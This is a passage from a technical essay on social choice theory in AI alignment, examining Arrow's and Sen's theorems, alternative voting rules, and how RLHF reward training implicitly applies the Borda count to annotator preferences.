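Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically, by which he means treating all users and annotators the same. He concludes from Sen's theorem that democratic training can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. For example, a student using a chatbot in class may not want to see language they consider racist, and Mishra thinks other people should have no say in that. He infers that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

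Mishra concludes that developers should disclose their voting rule in the model card, the document published with a model to describe it. Otherwise, two companies whose annotators have the same preferences could produce differently aligned models, and an auditor couldn't tell why. He thinks it would be simplest if all developers agreed on one rule, but admits that it isn't obvious how they would. He also concludes that developers should build families of models aligned to particular groups or tasks, and that policy should encourage smaller developers who do this.

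The case for disclosure is good, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Three reasonable rules choose three different winners from the same 23 ballots, which is reason enough to ask which rule a developer used. The claim about uniqueness goes beyond the theorem. Arrow's conditions don't include equal treatment of voters, and Mishra himself notes that a rule giving two annotators all the power would still meet the no-dictator condition. Many rules treat voters equally and fail IIA. Arrow's theorem doesn't settle whether one of them is better than the rest.

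The argument from Sen is weaker. Sen proved that rights and Pareto conflict for some combinations of preferences. In his example, the conflict would disappear if Prude stopped caring what Lewd reads. So the theorem doesn't prove Mishra's claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

His own example has no conflict either. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party, one in the order 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. The first annotator's right requires statement 3 to be ranked above 1, and the second's requires 2 above 3. The order 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the annotators' only shared preference, which is for 3 over 1.

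Giving each group its own model doesn't avoid Sen's theorem either. Suppose Prude and Lewd each choose whether their own chatbot tells crude jokes. Prude wants both chatbots clean but cares more about Lewd's, while Lewd wants both crude but cares more about Prude's. Prude will keep his clean and Lewd will make his crude, although both would prefer the reverse. Separate models protect each user's choice but violate the Pareto principle. That may well be the right decision, since a preference about somebody else's chatbot arguably shouldn't count for much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen thought even the Pareto principle's limited requirements might be morally excessive.

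### Does reward training fall under Arrow's theorem?

A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking is complete and can't contain a cycle, which satisfies social ordering. Reward training also has to produce scores however the annotators disagree, which amounts to universal domain, and normally no annotator is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore violate Pareto or IIA for some combinations of preferences.

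Standard RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). When a reward model is free to give each response any score, it ranks responses by their Borda scores, which depend on the other responses in the comparison. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which RLHF favours B over R when they are the only two alternatives, but can give R the highest reward when others are added.

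RLHF's reward scores don't avoid Arrow's theorem. The theorem concerns rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, and the scores are learned from comparisons that don't record this either. An annotator who slightly prefers a response gives the same label as one who finds the other response appalling. DPO starts from the same labels, so it has the same limitation.

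*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) is more hopeful. It attributes Arrow's theorem to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: that one person's strength of preference can't be compared with another's, and that voters need an incentive to be honest. The honesty constraint belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on misreported votes, not to Arrow's. The point about strength of preference is correct in principle, since a system that knew how much each person stood to gain or lose could add up the amounts, but ordinary comparison data don't contain that information.

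Asking for less than a full ranking doesn't help much either. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for procedures that return only a winner or a set of acceptable alternatives.

### How much this matters to a developer

Arrow proved that every procedure breaks one of his conditions for some combination of rankings, but such combinations could be rare. Three annotators can rank three responses without ties in 216 ways, and majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of them. A developer who knew that cycles were uncommon might reasonably use majority voting and handle the exceptions separately.

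Conitzer and colleagues think IIA is the condition to weaken for those who want a procedure that always works. With rankings alone, they argue, keeping IIA leads to dictators, small groups that decide everything, or individuals with a veto. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed, for instance, that if only strict preferences have to be transitive, the other conditions leave a group of oligarchs who decide whenever they agree and can each block any strict preference that goes against their own. Compared with that, letting C's position affect the choice between A and B seems a small concession. It does have a practical drawback in training, because the order of two responses may depend on what else the model happened to generate.

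Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that a democracy relying on direct public input is unworkable. They argue that the desirable axioms depend on the kind of decision, and that RLHF differs from an election in ways that change the axioms. They represent each prompt and response as a list of features, and each annotator as a list of weights on those features. This lets their version of the Pareto axiom cover text and people absent from the training data. If everyone in the population values one text more than another by at least some margin, the reward model should score the first higher by at least that margin.

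They are right that many axioms need rewriting, but Arrow's theorem still applies despite most of the differences. A prompt has endless possible responses, but the proof needs only three. Describing responses by their features doesn't usually restrict the rankings enough to avoid the theorem either. Suppose the sharp joke is bold, the mild joke is warm and the refusal is cautious. An annotator who cares most about boldness, then warmth, then caution ranks them in that order. Other weights produce every other ranking, so these three responses again have a universal domain.

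Majority voting can't produce a cycle in the exceptional case where all the responses lie on a single line and annotators' utilities rise or fall steadily along it, because everyone with a preference then holds one of two opposite rankings. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that people's utilities can be described by features and weights in a wide class of cases. Whenever utilities can take this linear form, alignment is an instance of what theorists call linear social choice.

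The difficulty also remains when ballots are sparse. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends Arrow's theorem to procedures that see only a sample of people's preferences on many issues. With at least three outcomes per issue and no restriction on preferences, no procedure can satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto and IIA as well as a convergence condition. A further theorem shows that the impossibility holds if and only if the possible preferences have a certain kind of cyclic structure. This fits Arrow's proof, which uses a Condorcet cycle to split the decisive group.

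One of the new axioms avoids the impossibility by using information about how much people care. Dai and Fleisig define Condorcet consistency for reward models in terms of the average reward that annotators assign to a text. This average can differ from the majority preference they say it captures. In the earlier example where the joke's 40 opponents care more than its 60 supporters, the average favours the refusal while the majority favours the joke. A reward model that scored every text by its average value to the population would satisfy their versions of Pareto and Condorcet consistency, and its order of two texts would depend only on how people valued those two. To build such a model, someone would first have to find out what those values are.

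### Ranking AI models by several measures

The same theorem also arises when researchers rank AI models on several measures at once, such as accuracy and speed. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each measure as a voter and the models as the alternatives. Their main data come from the published HELM MMLU results for 23 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Four of their six measures concern accuracy, and the other two are running time and output length.

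Averaging the models' ranks, which is equivalent to the Borda count, can reverse the order of two models when another is added. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which reversed their order. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's speed rank. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

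Pairwise majority voting avoids these reversals but can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues look for a way out in universal domain, which they consider unreasonable for benchmarks because measures tend to be related in systematic ways. They give three conditions, each of which is enough for majority voting to meet all of Arrow's other requirements:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** one can arrange the models along a line so that each measure has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The number of measures must be odd.
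- **Group-separable rankings:** any set of three or more models divides into two groups such that every measure puts one group entirely above the other, though not necessarily the same one. The number of measures must again be odd.
- **Nearly identical rankings:** any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 illustrate the first condition. On questions about human ageing, the newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. With the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, all three rankings are single-peaked, and it beats each of the others on two of the three measures. A majority cycle among three alternatives requires each to come last in some ranking, but the middle one never comes last in a single-peaked ranking.

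The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 41 per cent of the combinations, rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They were group-separable in every subject in 35 per cent, and nearly identical in every subject in 13 per cent. At least one of these conditions held in every subject in 46 per cent. But the conditions hold most often when the measures are nearly duplicates. The four accuracy measures all check whether the model gave the right answer, and differ only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allow. When three of these were the voters, 99.98 per cent of the rankings for individual subjects were single-peaked. When the voters were one accuracy measure, running time and output length, 40 per cent were.

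If two of three measures always agree, majority voting follows them and the third has no influence. Each of the two is then a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, at least on the rankings that occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Zelig, a member of a three-person committee who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. He is on the winning side every time, so he counts as a dictator even though he has no power. This seems harmless in Zelig's case, but in a benchmark it would matter a good deal if the measure without influence was the one users cared about.

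These results are about measures, and human annotators may disagree in less orderly ways. In the dispute over the joke, one group put the mild joke last, although it lies between the sharp joke and the refusal. If that group had preferred the mild joke to the sharp one, the rankings would have been single-peaked and the mild joke would have beaten both of the others. Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for such structure before relying on majority voting. A developer could test for it by having one group of annotators rank the same short list of responses, though the result might well differ between jokes and medical advice.

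## Which axiom can be given up, and what does each choice cost?

A developer gains little by giving up non-dictatorship or Pareto, two of Arrow's conditions. Without non-dictatorship, one person's ranking determines the group's ranking. A company that writes its model's rules alone comes close to this, but it isn't combining anyone's preferences.

Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, explain why dropping Pareto helps so little. Suppose we replace Pareto with a much weaker condition, that for any two alternatives, some set of ballots puts the first above the second in the collective ranking. A theorem by Murakami and Wilson shows that there must still be a dictator or an inverse dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences are all reversed in the collective ranking. If we drop the weaker condition too, the alternatives fall into blocks whose order doesn't depend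 on the votes, and each block has its own dictator or inverse dictator. A policy that a chatbot must refuse certain requests, whatever annotators prefer, fixes an order in this way. The policy may be wise, but it doesn't settle disagreements about the responses it permits.

The remaining options are to weaken IIA, universal domain or transitivity, to collect information beyond rankings, or to return something other than one fixed result for everyone.

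### Letting other alternatives count

Holliday and Kelley give an example in which IIA is too strong. Three annotators rank three responses A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, and C is last on every ballot, so it seems reasonable to put A first. If C then moves up on two ballots, the rankings become A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Nobody has changed their order of A and B, so IIA still requires A above B. But these ballots form the cycle from the dispute over the joke, and any reason for putting A above B applies equally to putting B above C and C above A. A rule that treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally must therefore declare a tie.

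On the 23 ballots from the comparison of voting rules, the Borda count puts C one point above B. Without A, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. Arrow's condition assumes a fixed list of options, but keeping A on the list and moving it to the bottom of every ballot also puts B ahead, by 36 points to 33.

The reversal comes from four annotators who rank C first, A second and B third. Because A is between them, C gains two points on B from each of these ballots instead of one. The ten annotators who prefer C to B therefore give C a 14-point lead, which outweighs the 13 points B gains from the annotators who prefer it.

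Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a voting rule should be free to respond to whether a voter ranks other alternatives between two options, because this carries information about how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. For example, if a voter's utilities for three alternatives are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average difference in utility is 1/4 between the first and second choices and 1/2 between the first and third. Maskin proves that the difference is larger on average when a third alternative is ranked between the two, provided the alternatives are interchangeable in advance, meaning that nobody yet has grounds to expect higher utility from one than from another.

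He therefore replaces IIA with a modified version, under which the collective order of x and y may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many alternatives each voter places between them. Borda satisfies this condition, while plurality and instant runoff still fail it. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies modified IIA, universal domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes first when the groups combine.

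For the core of the proof, suppose voters hold only three rankings: x > y > z, z > x > y, and y > z > x. Let s be the share of voters who hold y > z > x.

1. If each ranking has a third of the voters, the ballots are symmetrical, so anonymity and neutrality force x and y to tie.
2. Voters with either of the first two rankings place x one position above y. By modified IIA, the split between those two groups makes no difference, so x and y tie whenever s is 1/3.
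3. By positive responsiveness, x is ahead when s is smaller than 1/3, and y is ahead when s is larger.

Borda gives the same answer. Each voter in the first two groups puts x one point further ahead of y, and each voter in the third puts x two points further behind, so x leads when (1 − s) − 2s is positive, or when s is below 1/3. For other profiles, Maskin splits the ballots into symmetrical pieces and recombines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

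Modified IIA alone doesn't single out Borda. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three alternatives that are far from Borda but still satisfy modified IIA, universal domain, anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and positive responsiveness. These rules match Borda on the three cyclic rankings and depart from it elsewhere. So the theorem also depends on ranking consistency, which Maskin considers mild because instant runoff, Copeland and Kemeny all satisfy it. His proof also assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters by adding an axiom that the rule must not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

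Maskin also claims that modified IIA is strong enough to prevent spoilers, the losing candidates whose presence changes the winner. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, disagree. Suppose three annotators prefer A to C and two prefer C to A. A new response B then appears directly below C on every ballot:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | B |
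| 2 | C | B | A |

Without B, A beats C by 3 to 2. With B, the Borda scores are 7 for C, 6 for A and 2 for B, so C wins. Adding B makes A lose, even though most annotators rank A first and B loses to both of the others head to head.

Maskin defines a spoiler differently from Holliday and Pacuit. He has in mind a candidate who would otherwise be last on every ballot and moves to the top of some. Such a candidate is never ranked between the other two, so modified IIA keeps the order of those two fixed. Holliday and Pacuit's definition fits chatbots better, since a paraphrase is usually ranked next to the original answer. The assumption that alternatives are interchangeable is also doubtful for model-generated text. If a model produces five versions of a mild joke, they widen the gap between a sharp joke and a refusal on many ballots without changing how strongly anyone feels.

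### Limiting how people can disagree

A developer can keep IIA and use majority voting if the annotators' rankings have enough structure. The best-known structure is single-peakedness, which some of the benchmark rankings had. Each voter has a favourite point on a line of alternatives and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats every other alternative head to head.

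Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a common medicine, and the possible answers differ only in how many warnings they include. A hundred annotators have these favourites:

| Warnings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 30 |

When the annotators are ordered by the number of warnings they favour, the 50th and 51st both want two. An answer with two warnings beats one with three or four because the 60 annotators whose favourite is two or fewer vote for it. It also beats an answer with one or none, with votes from at least the 65 annotators whose favourite is two or more. Plurality would choose four warnings, although 60 annotators prefer two to four.

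Real answers differ in more than one respect, so there may be no single line that fits every annotator's ranking. Two annotators who both want few warnings may still disagree about whether plain language or completeness matters more. Holliday and Kelley also object that limiting the domain doesn't solve the practical problem, because a democracy can't adopt a constitution that voids all votes if the ballots fail some mathematical test. A developer has slightly more freedom, because it can test the ballots first and use another rule when they fail, but that other rule will violate one of Arrow's remaining conditions.

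The Bradley–Terry model implies a similar restriction. It assumes that a single set of scores, one per response, determines what share of annotators prefers one response to another. The majority then prefers the higher-scoring response in every pair, so majorities can't cycle. That assumption is plausible when annotators differ only by random error, but it is false for the three groups in the dispute over the joke.

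Discussion might bring people's rankings closer to a common line even if they still disagree about the best point on it. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue with the help of briefing materials and experts. Participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked after the discussion than before. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. This is encouraging for a citizens' panel that writes principles for a model. Annotators usually compare responses alone, so a developer would have to organise a discussion for them.

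### Accepting fewer verdicts

Arrow requires the group ranking to be transitive for ties as well as for strict preferences. Quasi-transitivity is a weaker condition that covers only strict preferences, so A may tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Weakening the condition gains very little, by Gibbard's theorem on oligarchs. If the rule must also treat all annotators alike, every annotator is an oligarch, and one response ranks above another only when every annotator prefers it. On the 23 ballots, no response is unanimously preferred to another, so all three tie.

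A still weaker condition forbids only cycles of strict preference. Suppose a rule meets this condition, satisfies IIA, treats alternatives alike and never penalises extra support. Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that if the voters are divided into as many groups as there are alternatives, at least one group can veto any verdict it unanimously opposes. With five responses and 100 annotators who count equally, any 20 annotators have this power. With 100 responses, each annotator has it alone. This is a serious problem for language models because their possible responses far outnumber annotators.

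Requiring a large majority also prevents cycles, but Holliday and Kelley point out that the threshold soon becomes impractical as alternatives are added. With $m$ alternatives, a verdict needs more than $(m-1)/m$ of the votes, which is two thirds for three responses and eight ninths for nine. On the 23 ballots, even the largest majority, 15 to 8, falls just short of two thirds.

Weakening IIA only slightly while keeping a full ranking doesn't help much. One such weakening lets the other alternatives turn a win for x over y into a tie but never reverse it. Holliday and Pacuit use a 1987 theorem by Baigent to show that, with four or more alternatives, no rule meeting this condition can always return a full ranking, respect unanimous preferences and treat voters alike. This also applies to reward models, because their scores always give a full ranking. If reward training respects unanimity and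 counts annotators equally, it must sometimes reverse the order of two responses even though no annotator has changed their mind about those two.

Split Cycle avoids these results by weakening both transitivity and IIA. On the 23 ballots, it disregards A's one-vote win over B. B defeats C and C defeats A, but B doesn't defeat A, because a majority prefers A to B. These defeats aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle, and Split Cycle always leaves at least one alternative undefeated.

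Holliday and Pacuit replace IIA with Coherent IIA. If x defeats y, it must still do so when other alternatives are removed or margins elsewhere shrink, as long as no voter changes their order of x and y. A new or stronger majority cycle can remove x's defeat of y, but no change elsewhere can make y defeat x. Holliday and Kelley explain this by separating the advantage of x over y, which depends only on how voters rank those two, from the standard that the advantage must exceed, which depends on the other alternatives. A's one-vote advantage over B is enough when C is absent, but C's presence creates a cycle and raises the standard to more than one vote.

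Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle settles more contests than any other rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and five further axioms:

- It treats voters alike and alternatives alike.
- It always leaves at least one alternative undefeated.
- If x defeats y, it still does so when every voter is duplicated.
- In a contest between two alternatives, moving the winner up a ballot never costs it the victory.
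- Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.

Their argument relies on symmetry. Suppose some rule lets x defeat y although x's margin over y is no larger than any other margin in a majority cycle containing them. By Coherent IIA, x still defeats y after all the margins in the cycle shrink to the same size. But the cycle is now symmetrical, so each alternative in it must defeat the next, which leaves all of them defeated.

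Split Cycle often needs a tie-break, and it doesn't fit into an ordinary reward model. Any scores that put B above C and C above A also put B above A, which Split Cycle is designed not to do.

### Collecting more than rankings

Amartya Sen restated Arrow's theorem for procedures that take each person's utilities as input, and showed that the impossibility remains as long as each person's scale can be stretched independently of everyone else's. Suppose one annotator rates a joke 10 and a refusal 0, while another rates the refusal 6 and the joke 0. Adding the ratings, the joke wins by 10 to 6. If the second annotator had doubled their scale, the refusal would have won by 12 to 10, even though neither person felt any differently.

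If the scales are comparable, a rule can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions together, as does the earlier reward model that scores each text by its average value to the population. A developer can add up utilities or use leximin, which favours the option whose worst-off person does best and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off.

Using strength of preference requires numbers that can be compared across people. Maskin observes that one can check a claimed ranking by offering the person a choice, but that no similar test exists for strength of preference. Choices between gambles reveal attitudes to risk, not strength of preference. People also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two alternatives. A minority that cares a little could claim to care a great deal, and nobody could easily show otherwise. The Borda count is a compromise that infers strength from rankings, but only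 by assuming that one voter's two-place gap always cancels two other voters' one-place gaps.

### Returning something other than one answer

A developer can give up a fixed result and let a lottery decide the outcome, for instance by following a randomly chosen annotator. The same prompt may then sometimes get a response that most people reject. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so Conitzer and colleagues see lotteries over responses as a natural option on controversial questions.

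A developer can also give up having one output for everyone and train different models for different groups, but people would then lose a common answer that they can discuss and hold the developer to.

### Two conflicts that don't involve IIA

Most voting theorists give up IIA, but other attractive axioms still conflict with each other. Condorcet consistency is incompatible with reinforcement, the axiom that if two separate groups elect the same alternative, the combined group does too. H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that only positional scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, satisfy universal domain, anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. None of these rules always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

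Nine ballots in two groups are enough to show the conflict directly:

| Group | Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | 2 | C | B | A |
| 2 | 2 | B | A | C |

In the first group, A beats B by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects A. The second group is a symmetric cycle, so a rule that treats voters and alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. Reinforcement then requires A to be among the winners when the groups are combined. But B beats both A and C by 5 to 4 in the combined group, so Condorcet consistency requires B alone to win.

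Participation and Condorcet consistency conflict in a similar way. A rule fails participation when some voters would have done better to stay away, a failure known as the no-show paradox. Moulin proved that every Condorcet-consistent rule with a single winner sometimes produces this paradox when there are four or more alternatives and at least 25 voters. With three alternatives, minimax with a fixed tie-break avoids it.

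Moulin's argument starts by ruling out some winners. Suppose a rule is Condorcet consistent and never produces the no-show paradox, and suppose X beats Y by 5 votes while X's worst defeat is by 3. Then Y can't win. If Y did win, it would still have to win after four more annotators joined who rank Y first and X second, because otherwise those four would have done better by not voting. But their votes would cut X's lead over Y to one and turn X's worst defeat into a one-vote win. X would then be the Condorcet winner, so the rule would have to elect X. The same reasoning applies whenever X's lead over Y exceeds X's worst defeat by at least two votes.

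Now take these 15 ballots:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 3 | A | D | C | B |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | C | A | D |

D beats both B and C by 7, and D's only defeat is by 5, so neither B nor C can win. A beats D by 5, and A's worst defeat is by 3, so D can't win either, which leaves A as the winner.

Then four more annotators arrive, all with the ranking C, A, B, D. C now beats A by 7, and C's worst defeat is by 5, so A can't win. B beats C by 5, and B's worst defeat is by 3, so C can't win either. The winner must be B or D. All four newcomers rank both below A, which would have won if they hadn't taken part.

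*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies this paradox to AI by treating a system's overall behaviour as a voting rule whose voters are its stakeholders. A stakeholder who contributes preferences may then like the system's output less than if they had contributed nothing. The paper proposes measuring how far a system satisfies each axiom, as well as asking whether it always does. That would suit a developer here, because how often the paradox occurs matters more in practice than whether it can occur.

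Both conflicts arise only when there is a majority cycle or a tie. If A is the Condorcet winner in two separate groups, it is also the Condorcet winner when they combine. If A is the Condorcet winner and new voters prefer A to B, they increase A's lead over B, so B can't become the Condorcet winner. Borda can fail without a cycle. In the earlier example with five annotators, A beats both rivals and has a majority of first places, yet Borda elects C.

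The drawbacks of Condorcet-consistent rules therefore matter less where cycles are rare. Holliday and Pacuit report that cycles have occurred in some large elections, but that there isn't enough research to know how common they are. A developer who often merges batches of annotations might still prefer Borda because it satisfies reinforcement.

### Letting people choose the axioms

People may disagree about the axioms too. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) proposes asking people what they think of the criteria and then deriving a choice of voting rule from their answers. The paper proves that only one way of combining these opinions satisfies five further axioms. Someone who rejects one of those five has no reason to accept the result, so people can still disagree, now about the axioms for combining opinions.

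Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, offer a more general framework that describes a decision by its ballots, rule and outcome, and defines an axiom as any test that a decision passes or fails. Some people care only about the outcome, some about whether it suits the ballots, and some about the rule itself. Abramowitz and Mattei examine a procedure called Voting by Axioms, which Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed in 2023. It goes through a list of axioms in order of priority until it finds one that permits only a single outcome for the given ballots, and then selects that outcome.

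Following an axiom in this way doesn't guarantee that the decision satisfies it. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Suppose a developer agrees to use Copeland when there is a Condorcet winner and Borda otherwise. The 23 ballots have no Condorcet winner, so the procedure elects C, the Borda winner. An annotator who insists on the Borda count might be satisfied to hear that the developer used it. But the procedure isn't the Borda count, because it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Saying that the developer used Borda therefore misleads this annotator, though it wouldn't mislead someone who only wanted the Borda winner to win this time.

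There may also be no single rule that pleases as many people as possible on every set of ballots. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with three people, where one cares which outcome goes with which ballots and the other two each insist on a different rule. Their results are purely formal and leave open how to find out which axioms people hold. Finding this out is a practical problem for a chatbot, because users see its answers but not what it would have said if the annotators had voted differently.

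### What each choice buys

Several training methods already make one of these choices, usually implicitly. According to *Aggregation*, the link between DPO and the Borda count assumes that comparisons are drawn uniformly from the reference policy and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and both assumptions often fail in practice.

| Given up | What it allows | Price | Where training makes this choice |
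|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | An order fixed in advance | Even unanimous wishes may not count | Fixed refusal policies |
| IIA | Borda, ranked pairs, Schulze and most other rules | Other responses on the list can reverse the order of two | Reward training and DPO |
| Universal domain | Majority voting, with the median as winner | No answer when the ballots don't fit | Reward training that assumes one Bradley–Terry model fits everyone |
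| Transitivity alone | Unanimity or very large majorities | Small groups can block verdicts | Not possible with a single score per response |
| Transitivity and part of IIA | Split Cycle | Several undefeated responses | Not possible with a single score per response |
| Rankings as the only input | Total utility, leximin | Ratings must be comparable and honest | Training on numerical ratings |
| A fixed result | Random choice of annotator, maximal lotteries | Some users get an unpopular response | Training a policy towards a chosen lottery |
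| One output for everyone | Models for separate groups | No common answer | Separate reward models |
| Condorcet consistency | Borda, plurality | A response can lose although it beats every rival | Reward training, where it follows Borda |
| Reinforcement and participation | Ranked pairs, Schulze, minimax | Merging groups or adding voters can backfire when majorities cycle | Not ordinary reward training |

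## Which voting rule does ordinary reward training already apply?

Developers who fit a reward model in the usual way come close to running a Borda count. The match is exact if they know what share of the population prefers each response to every other response, and if the reward model can give any response any score. Neither condition holds in practice, and limits on the possible scores cause further problems. But the ideal case separates the effect of the training loss from the effects of scarce data and imperfect models.

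### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developers draw responses for comparison, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers y to z. The Borda score of y is then its average win rate against a randomly drawn response:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

If the developers draw every response on a list equally often, this gives the same order as the usual Borda points.

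The proof in the survey by Halpern and colleagues has two steps. At the minimum of the logistic loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. This gives the first-order condition

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and the right side is its true average win rate. The fitted scores therefore predict every response's average correctly, though they may be wrong about particular pairs.

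Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the predicted average win rate of a response with reward $t$. The function is the same for all responses, and it increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ is increasing. The first-order condition becomes $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The argument holds only if the scores are finite. If a response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so no finite score minimizes the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores and proves that this gives a single finite solution, which keeps the Borda order when all pairs are equally likely.

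The first-order condition is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and several others rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry. All of them assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in something close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

On the 23 ballots used earlier, the fitted rewards are about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C. The reward model predicts that C beats A 57 per cent of the time and beats B 51 per cent of the time. The true figures are 65 and 43 per cent, which have the same average. The model ranks C first, B second and A third, which contradicts two of the three majorities.

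### Small gaps, large shifts

These rewards are close together, but the next step of training can magnify the differences. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the trained policy gives them these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 35% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

C leads B by one Borda point. With $\beta$ at 0.01, that lead is enough to make the trained model almost never produce B, although most annotators prefer B to C.

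The Borda order determines which response gains most relative to the reference model, but which response ends up most likely also depends on the reference model's probabilities and on $\beta$. If the reference model gave B a probability of 80 per cent and $\beta$ were 1, B would still be by far the most common answer. DPO uses the same loss and policy formula, so in the ideal case it follows the same Borda order.

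### The sample of responses affects the result

A Borda score depends on the opponents. Suppose the developers draw both responses in each pair independently from $D$, and the 23 annotators keep the same opinions throughout:

| Share of A, B, C in the sample | Order of rewards |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | C, B, A |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | B, C, A |
| 20%, 75%, 5% | A, B, C |

Any of the three responses can come first, depending on how often each appears in the comparisons. C does well because it beats A by a wide margin, so it falls relative to B when A appears rarely. A narrowly beats B and loses badly to C, so it comes first when it is compared almost only with B.

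The model being trained often generates the responses, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce affect how the annotators' preferences count. A developer who changes the sampling temperature or filters out some kinds of answers may change the winner without asking anyone a new question. Paraphrases of an answer have a similar effect, because other answers are then compared with that kind of answer more often.

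The theorem also requires the number of judgments on each pair to depend only on how often each response appears. If the developers collect extra judgments on a few difficult pairs, each response has its own version of the function $f$, and the fitted order may not be a Borda order for any sample.

### Majority labels and single labels

Developers sometimes ask several annotators about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. This changes the voting rule even though the loss stays the same. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

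This follows from the Borda argument. After the developers reduce the labels, each response's recorded win rate against another is either 1 or 0, so its average win rate depends only on how many opponents it beats. On the 23 ballots, each response beats one other, so all three get the same reward and the trained policy is the same as the reference model.

In the earlier example with five annotators, where Borda elected C, majority labels would give A the highest reward because A beats both of the others. But majority labels erase the difference between a narrow majority and unanimity. For the joke that 60 of 100 annotators preferred, they raise the best-fitting reward gap from 0.41 to infinity, though in practice a penalty on large scores or stopping training early keeps it finite.

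Xiao and colleagues also prove that when exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, reward training is Condorcet consistent and reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists. This holds even if different people judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. The result seems to contradict the Borda theorem. Xiao and colleagues offer it as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite failing so many axioms in theory.

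The contradiction disappears once one asks whose majority the theorem refers to. With one label per pair, the "majority" is one person, and a "Condorcet winner" is a response that won all of its recorded comparisons. Counting wins then gives the Borda and Copeland orders at once. In all three results, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate in the labels, and only the labels differ:

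| Labels | Order of rewards |
|---|---|
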